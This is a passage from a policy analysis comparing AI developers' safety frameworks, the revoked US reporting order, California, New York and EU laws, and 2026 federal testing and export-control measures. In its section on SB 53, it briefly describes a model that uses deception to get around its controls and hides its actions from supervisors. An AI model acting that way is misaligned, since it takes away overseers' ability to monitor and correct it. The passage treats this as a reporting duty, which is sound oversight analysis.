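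Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. According to the policy's change log, it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that its main worry about weapons was that many people would use an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft.

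One employee could do more harm than that argument implies. An employee who copied the weights and posted them online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not undo the release. The company may still have been right that this was less likely than a successful trick, but the revised standard fell short of SL3, which covers insider threats.

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards by ASL. It now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and to extend them to more uses if a model could help expert teams make novel biological or chemical weapons. For models that pose this danger, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4, but it does not commit to doing so on its own.

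OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, was vaguer. It promised security "appropriately tailored" to any model that posed a "high" or "critical" risk before safeguards, to prevent the model's theft. The April 2025 revision requires security controls that meet a "High standard" once a model reaches high capability in any tracked category. If a model reaches critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

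*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to critical capabilities. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Promising to stop until a standard exists is safer than promising to improvise, but it gives the company a strong reason to write an easy standard quickly.

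Google DeepMind followed RAND's scale most closely. Its February 2025 framework recommended a RAND level for each capability threshold, from about SL2 for help with biological weapons to about SL4 for fully automated AI research. SL2 looks low for biological weapons because it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Anthropic's standard for a similar danger remained higher even after the company narrowed it.

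### Protecting know-how as well as weights

A thief who learns how a company trains its models, rather than just taking one model's weights, might be able to make better models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to cover this know-how and identified 44 ways it could leak, including casual conversations and conference talks.

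If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a year's improvements reduce it by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A rival that stole those improvements could therefore train as if it had nearly three times as many chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found know-how harder to protect than weights, because it exists in employees' heads as well as in code and documents. A developer might reasonably aim to protect its weights at SL4 but its methods only at the equivalent of SL2.

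The order covered tampering with training and the theft of weights, but it did not clearly require companies to report how they kept their methods secret. OpenAI said in its update for the Paris AI summit that it was using access controls and internal and external break-in tests to protect training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets" (OpenAI (2025)). MIRI asked BIS to cover such secrets, including how companies divided them between teams. This would have improved the reports, provided companies described only the protections, not the secrets themselves.

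### What companies promised to tell governments

Section 4.2 required developers to report to the US government even if they had found nothing alarming. Companies' voluntary promises to inform governments usually applied only after a model had become dangerous, or let the company decide what was appropriate.

In May 2024, the sixteen companies at the Seoul summit signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to tell the public how they assessed and managed severe risks, unless doing so would make those risks worse or expose business secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They would still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

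Under the commitments, each company could decide which details were too sensitive to publish and when it was appropriate to share them. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, therefore went too far in saying the commitments would ensure that leading companies provided transparency and accountability. The text defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the home government of Zhipu.ai, a signatory, was China's.

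Anthropic's October 2024 policy was more specific. The company promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. It would "likely" share evaluation details with the government instead of publishing them if it kept training a model or gave it only a limited release. It also planned to give AI safety institutes its confidential list of worrying weapons-related abilities, so that officials could see what it was testing for.

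In February 2025, Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This promise was narrower than Anthropic's. If Google DeepMind believed its safeguards had dealt with the risk, the clause gave it no reason to tell anyone, although officials might have wanted to check that belief.

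OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with US government actors if a model could meaningfully help someone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. In February 2025, it had also said that it shared threat intelligence with governments. Threat intelligence concerns people who try to abuse a model, such as state-backed hackers. It can show officials how criminals use existing models, but not what an unreleased model can do.

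Anthropic's policies show how the order and a framework would have treated the same model at different stages:

| Stage | Order | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a large training run | Report it to the government | No notice promised | No notice promised |
| Using a model only inside the company | Report red-team results | Likely share evaluation details with the government | Publish a discussion within 30 days of deciding that the model adds significant risk |
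| Finding that a model needs safeguards above ASL-2 | Report results and safeguards | Notify the government | No separate notice promised |
| Releasing a model | No report tied to release | Publish summaries of its assessments | Publish a discussion if the model is significantly more capable |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy dropped the promise to notify the US government. The company still says it will share policy recommendations about novel weapons with policymakers, but that differs from telling them that a particular model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where legal requirements go beyond its policy, as OpenAI already does with its Frontier Governance Framework. A voluntary promise to notify officials matters less when a law requires notification, but the laws may not cover the same events.

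### What companies promised to tell the public

Companies usually publish their test results in a system card or model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The frameworks added an explanation, which the order did not require, of why the company thought a model had or had not reached a dangerous level.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, staff had to write a Capability Report before the company decided that a model could stay under ASL-2. The report had to set out the ways someone might cause a catastrophe with the model, give the test results and show that the testers had tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve with further training and better techniques. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of these reports, without the sensitive details, when it released a model.

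Under the order, BIS could have received the same test results without any of this reasoning. Suppose a model correctly answered 60% of a set of difficult biology questions. An official would not know whether that was alarming unless the company explained what a novice could do with those answers and which steps in making a weapon would still be too hard. If the company published its explanation, independent biologists could challenge it.

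OpenAI promised in 2023 to maintain a frequently updated scorecard showing each risk before and after safeguards. Its 2025 framework requires a Capabilities Report, which goes to an internal safety group. OpenAI also promises to share summaries of its research on less well-understood risks "where feasible".

OpenAI also answered a standard set of questions for a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's work on AI. Its answers, published as the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), are on a website run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Standard questions make companies easier to compare, as BIS's survey presumably did, and the public can read these answers. But the scheme is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can stay out.

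Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced Capability Reports with broader Risk Reports, which the company promises to publish every three to six months, close to the quarterly schedule BIS proposed. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and describe Anthropic's security measures. Later reports must also mention noteworthy departures from those measures. Outsiders can therefore track changes in security over time, which they could not do with a confidential survey.

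The public versions may still leave out trade secrets, legally restricted information and anything that could help someone cause harm. To compensate, Anthropic gives outside reviewers a nearly complete version. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning and the redactions.

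This is a good way to allow scrutiny while protecting secrets, but Anthropic guarantees it only under two conditions. The report must cover a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, or speed up research comparably in another sensitive field, and the redactions must remove information important for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met. Its employees can read the complete reports and could object if the company avoided a review, whereas BIS would have had no such check on a company that sent it a misleading summary.

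### What only the order demanded

None of the three developers promised in its framework to tell the US government about a training run months before it began, report the location of every large computing cluster, or list everyone who held a model's weights. These are also the facts a company has the best reasons not to publish. A competitor could use a planned training run to guess when a new model would arrive, and a thief could use a list of weight holders to find which holder had the weakest security.

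MIRI put the location of model weights in the most secret of its proposed tiers. Public frameworks are a poor place to disclose such facts, but a confidential report to the government can include them.

The three facts would have been most useful together. A developer might, for example, have told BIS in April that it would start training in September on a cluster in Texas and store a second copy of the weights with a cloud company. Officials who knew of a hacking campaign against that company could then have warned the developer before the weights existed. A system card published the following spring would have come too late for such a warning.

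The frameworks required some of the same information internally. Anthropic, for example, had to document how a model would meet its security standard on a partner's systems, so it would have needed little extra work to tell BIS who held its weights.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Developers were inconsistent in publishing model documentation in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, in a version it described as experimental, but did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

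Both companies relied on labels they chose themselves. Calling a model "experimental" does not make it less dangerous, and hundreds of thousands of people can still use it. OpenAI's defence was better, because the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than those already released. But under OpenAI's 2025 framework, its own safety group decides whether unclear cases are covered. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was a crude measure of danger, but a company could not avoid it by calling a model experimental.

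Companies have also made some disclosures promptly. OpenAI disclosed its finding about Astra within a day, and Anthropic produced its first Risk Report in February 2026, the same month it adopted the requirement to produce one.

Independent scores suggest that disclosure remains patchy across the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, rates companies on 100 indicators of what they publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added several companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies disclosed less.

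In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a scoring rubric for the eight White House commitments and applied it to the public disclosures of the 16 companies that had signed them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero on that measure means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company protected its weights as promised. A company with excellent security might publish nothing about it to avoid helping attackers. If BIS had asked for test results as well as descriptions, the order's confidential reports could have shown officials which of the 11 companies had good security and which had only promised it.

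Promises to notify governments are even harder to check. If Anthropic had told an agency that a model needed ASL-3, neither side would have had to say so publicly. Outsiders likewise could not tell whether the Seoul signatories had shared a great deal with their home governments or almost nothing. Companies could fix much of this by publishing the date of each notice and the agency that received it, which would not help anyone steal a model.

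## The revocation of January 2025 and the reporting duties that exist now

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and nearly 15 months after Biden signed it. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to report some of the same information. The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, and in June 2026 it also used export controls.

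### The promise and the reasons

The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, which its platform committee approved on 8 July and its convention adopted a week later. Time reported that the promise worried some AI experts. According to the platform, Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The complaint about leftwing ideas fits the order's parts on discrimination and civil rights much better than section 4.2, which dealt with training plans, stolen weights and tests for weapons and hacking.

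Trump kept his promise to revoke the AI order with Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is 59th on its list of 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The opening section criticises diversity programmes and border and climate policy, but doesn't mention AI.

The White House gave its reasons for the revocation three days later, with Executive Order 14179. Its accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), calls Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and accuses him of imposing government control over AI development and deployment. The fact sheet also credits the new order with the revocation, which had already happened on 20 January.

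The fact sheet's complaint about burdensome requirements was a weak description of the reporting duties. The duties gave officials no control over training or releases, and reporting would have cost little compared with a training run. The fact sheet does not name any burdensome requirement or estimate what one cost. Trump went further in December 2025, calling the old order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yet xAI probably did much of Grok-3's training while the order was in force.

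Adam Thierer had a better objection. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he said the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Even people who support the reporting duties, which Thierer dislikes, can agree that an executive order was a poor place for them, because Trump could revoke it without Congress.

Some of the early criticism was about what would replace Biden's order. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called the 23 January order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He also said agencies had already frozen their work under Biden's order by then. If he was right, the revocation affected Commerce's work almost immediately.

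### What ended

The revocation ended Biden's instruction to Commerce to require reports "on an ongoing basis". It also ended the temporary thresholds and NIST's assignment to write red-teaming guidance for the reports.

Section 5 of the second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required three of Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that stood in the way of American AI dominance. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions where the law allowed. If that took time, they had to grant companies every available exemption in the meantime.

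There was little left of the reporting duties to suspend, because BIS's survey had closed eleven months earlier and the proposed quarterly rule did not yet bind anyone. Neither of Trump's orders required BIS to destroy the answers it had collected. Those answers should also have remained confidential, because their confidentiality comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, not from Biden's order.

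The revocation removed only part of the basis for the separate plan for cloud providers. In March 2025 the White House notified Congress that the revocation had left in place the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015. Trump's list of revoked orders also doesn't include the order on identity checks for foreign cloud customers, which he had signed in January 2021. Commerce could still finish setting up those checks, but it no longer had an instruction to make cloud companies report foreigners' AI training runs.

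### The rule that BIS neither finished nor clearly withdrew

The quarterly reporting rule never took effect. Its formal status is less clear than one would expect, given that the executive order behind it was revoked.

Twice a year, agencies publish an agenda of the rules they are working on. BIS's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Read literally, this means BIS's next step would be to issue a final version, months after Trump had called the underlying requirements harmful.

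It was more likely left over from an earlier document, since agencies carry old text from one planning document to the next. For example, the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 financial year says the department consults the public "consistent with Executive Order 14094", an order on regulatory review that Trump had revoked on the same day as the AI order. The same statement describes BIS's plans for its industrial-base regulations, which the reporting rule would have amended, but the planned change it names is about copper tariffs.

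A later agenda does not settle the question. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, published in 2026 by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, sorts Commerce's rules into short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn. One withdrawn item, a plan for export controls on brain-computer interfaces, had also been on the spring 2025 agenda. The AI reporting rule is not in any of the four groups, but the firm covered only rules affecting international trade, so it may have left this one out as irrelevant.

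The rule is best described as dormant. BIS does not appear to have published either a final version or a notice of withdrawal. BIS had justified the rule as a way of carrying out Biden's order, so reviving it would require a new explanation based on section 705 alone and, after more than two years of change in the industry, probably a new round of comments.

### What survived

Section 4 of Trump's revocation order leaves intact "the authority granted by law" to any department, which includes Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Obama's 2012 order, which delegated the Section 705 power to Commerce, is not among the 78 orders and memoranda that Trump revoked. According to Commerce's statement of priorities, BIS still administers regulations for surveys of industries that support national defense. The day after the revocation, BIS could therefore still lawfully have sent AI developers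 another mandatory questionnaire, though it was no longer instructed to. Section 705 will lapse if Congress stops renewing it.

The companies' safety frameworks also remained in place, since they had never depended on the order. For most of 2025 they were the main source of information about dangerous abilities in American models, though the results were uneven, as already described.

### The state and European laws

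California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of its duties, and all of its fines, apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

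New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. Its duties start on 1 January 2027, so as of 5 December 2026 no company had to comply with them yet.

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice details how companies can comply, and those that don't sign it must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

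| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and code of practice | Federal arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Much the same | 10^25 operations, for models offered in the EU | Hacking ability, judged by a classified test; participation voluntary |
| Training plans | No report | No report | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing a model will pass the threshold | No report |
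| Weight security | Published framework, reviewed yearly; changes public within 30 days | Published framework | Framework and model report to the EU's AI Office, by release | No report |
| Test results | Published summary by release; summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Published summary by release | Model report to the AI Office, by release | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days before wider release |
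| Clusters | No report | No report | No register; compute used for each model documented and available on request | No report |
| Incidents | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary sharing of software vulnerabilities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for declining to take part |

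The threshold and penalty in each column apply to every duty listed there, except that a smaller developer in California must report incidents but can't be fined under the Act for failing to.

### Training plans now go to Brussels

Nobody in the United States is now entitled to advance notice of a large training run. The closest equivalent is in the European Union, where a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before a large run begins, because they already have to reserve the chips in advance.

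A company might decide on 15 April 2027 to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 September and to sell the model in Europe the following March. Under BIS's proposed rule, US federal officials would have learned of the run on 15 April. Under the AI Act, EU officials should learn of it by 29 April if the company estimates the run's compute when it makes the decision. If the company waits until the end of August to make that estimate, the notice may arrive after training has started. State officials in California and New York would hear nothing until there was a model to assess.

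The European notice requires less information than the report Biden wanted. It is meant to establish that a model is above the threshold, whereas Biden's report would have described how the company prevents tampering during a particular training run. The notice also doesn't cover models that a company never intends to offer in Europe, such as one built for an American intelligence agency. But for most commercial models, it gives a European regulator information that the US government stopped requiring in January 2025.

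### Security, theft and other incidents

In California, a large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The law, like section 4.2 of the order, sets no minimum level of security. However, a company can be fined for breaking the promises in its own framework, which the order did not provide for. The company can still weaken those promises if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

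None of these laws appears to ask for a list of everyone who holds a copy of the weights.

Under California's incident rules, unauthorised copying of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and uses them without causing either, the rules do not require the developer to report the theft. The European code covers theft much better. Its signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the theft of weights. An American developer could therefore have to report a theft to the EU's AI Office within five days, with no AI-specific deadline for telling the US federal government.

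California's SB 53 also covers deception, which the order's four test areas had left out. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have a lot of discretion in judging that risk, but a company that caught its model hiding its actions from supervisors in ordinary use would now have to consider whether it must report this within 15 days.

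Every year from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised totals of the incidents reported to it. BIS published no such figures about its survey.

### Test results and clusters

Large developers in California must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, no later than the release of a new model. White House officials had described this pre-release deadline in 2023, but section 4.2 did not contain it. The deadline is the day of release, so it gives officials no time to react. Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public if they explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

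The quarterly summaries on internal use may be more valuable. A developer can run a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it, and of the four columns, only California's includes a regular report on that period. But the company can propose a different schedule, and it must send a summary of "any" assessment it has made. A developer with no assessments would therefore have little to send, which is the same problem that the words "has conducted" raised.

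European officials get the most complete documents. Under the code, a company has to explain in its model report why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and the AI Office can ask for more information or test the model itself. A company with €10 billion in worldwide sales could also be fined €300 million, roughly 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

California also settled a question BIS had left open, whether fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold. Its 10^26 operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A student who lightly adjusts a large enough open model might therefore count as a "frontier developer", but would avoid the fines and most of the duties because they don't have $500 million in revenue. The revenue test also spares the volunteers Mozilla was worried about. But revenue is a crude measure of danger, and a well-funded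 start-up with few customers could fall below the threshold too.

Cluster reporting is the only one of the order's requirements with no equivalent today. No company has to tell any of these governments where its large clusters are or how fast they run. European officials can ask how much compute went into a particular model, but they would not learn of a cluster whose owner reports no model. Nothing has replaced the cluster reports, which were the order's only check, and a partial one, on developers' own figures.

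The federal government may yet weaken state reporting duties. In his December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 stands unless Congress or a court displaces it. A federal standard would be welcome if it covered the gaps in reporting on training plans, theft and clusters. If it mainly removed California's reports, American officials at every level would know less than they do now.

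### Testing agreements and the order of June 2026

Federal officials see some models before release. The AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements were voluntary, did not include every leading developer and did not provide for publishing the results.

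Trump built on this approach when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order has two main parts for developers. Under a voluntary framework, companies let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Companies and agencies can also share information about software vulnerabilities through a clearinghouse led by the Treasury.

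The order did not define a covered frontier model. It told officials to develop a classified set of tests within 60 days and to decide on the basis of a model's hacking ability. This is close to the reverse of Biden's design:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Mainly training compute | Hacking ability |
| Can a developer tell in advance? | Yes, by counting operations | Only roughly, since the tests are classified |
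| Risks covered | Biology, hacking, tool use, self-replication | Mainly hacking |
| What officials get | The company's account of its tests | The model |
| When | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Up to 30 days before wider release |
| If a company declines | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | No stated consequence |

Testing a model directly gives officials better evidence than a company's report on it. They can choose their own tests, repeat any that look doubtful, and avoid guessing how hard the company's red team tried. But 30 days is a short time for careful testing, and a thief may already have copied the weights by then. A model that is good at biology but poor at hacking might not be covered.

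The Congressional Research Service also noted that major developers might decline to take part and that officials might draw the criteria too narrowly. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would also create a target for attackers, a concern industry groups had raised about BIS's inbox in 2024. Companies that join might face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. Officials could then receive some of the information Biden wanted, but only from companies that choose to join.

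How the framework works in practice is largely unknown. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Biden's section 4.2 had faults, but its text was public, so anyone could read what companies had to report.

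### Export controls and the argument about licensing

On 12 June 2026, before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Trump had signed the order ten days earlier, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Such a ban can make a model unavailable to everyone, because a company that sells through the internet can't easily check each user's nationality, and American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days.

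On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of users vetted by the government. It was responding to pressure rather than to a published rule. OpenAI said it did not think this vetting process "should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk consultancy RANE.

Critics on both the right and the left concluded that the framework was not truly voluntary. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had argued from the start, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the June order was really an involuntary system of preapproval, and took the two cases as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model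 Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing and invokes no statute that could support it, and predicted that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it. That is a good reading of the order, but the government used export-control laws instead. Commerce already had these laws, under which a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best model for 19 days has reason to ask the government first, even without a licensing statute.

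The critics are mostly right, at least about models with strong hacking abilities, because after June 2026 a sensible lawyer would have advised a developer not to refuse a request. Only two cases are known, however, and one of them was a request that OpenAI accepted. In one respect the arrangement is worse than an ordinary licensing system, where an applicant can read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS relayed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* likewise described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

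RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Even a 19-day pause gives foreign customers who lost access a good reason to keep a second supplier.

Khan also said that officials who had been dismissive of the risks had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed. This is the strongest practical argument against the way Trump ended the reporting duties, which his administration had called onerous. Quarterly reports would not have guaranteed a warning about Fable, because BIS's draft had gaps. But officials who had spent two years reading about planned training runs and hacking tests would have been better placed to judge whether a model was dangerous, and perhaps to ask for a safeguard before its release instead of taking it off the market afterwards.

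### Bills in Congress

Congress has not restored mandatory reporting to the federal government. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service named two relevant proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations before deployment, but it mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, then still a discussion draft, would outline frameworks for transparency and assessment, and for testing the security of frontier models.

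Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, introduced a bill closer to section 4.2 in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and would make developers give the Department of Energy whatever it needed to evaluate a model, possibly including the code and the weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did.

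This goes well beyond reporting. It would fix the order's two worst weaknesses, the trivial fine and the lack of any duty to test, but it would also give one department a veto over new models. A narrower law could require notice of large training runs and clusters, prompt reports of stolen weights, and test results before release, and set fines in proportion to a company's revenue. It would leave decisions about withdrawing a model to a separate process with published criteria. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced.
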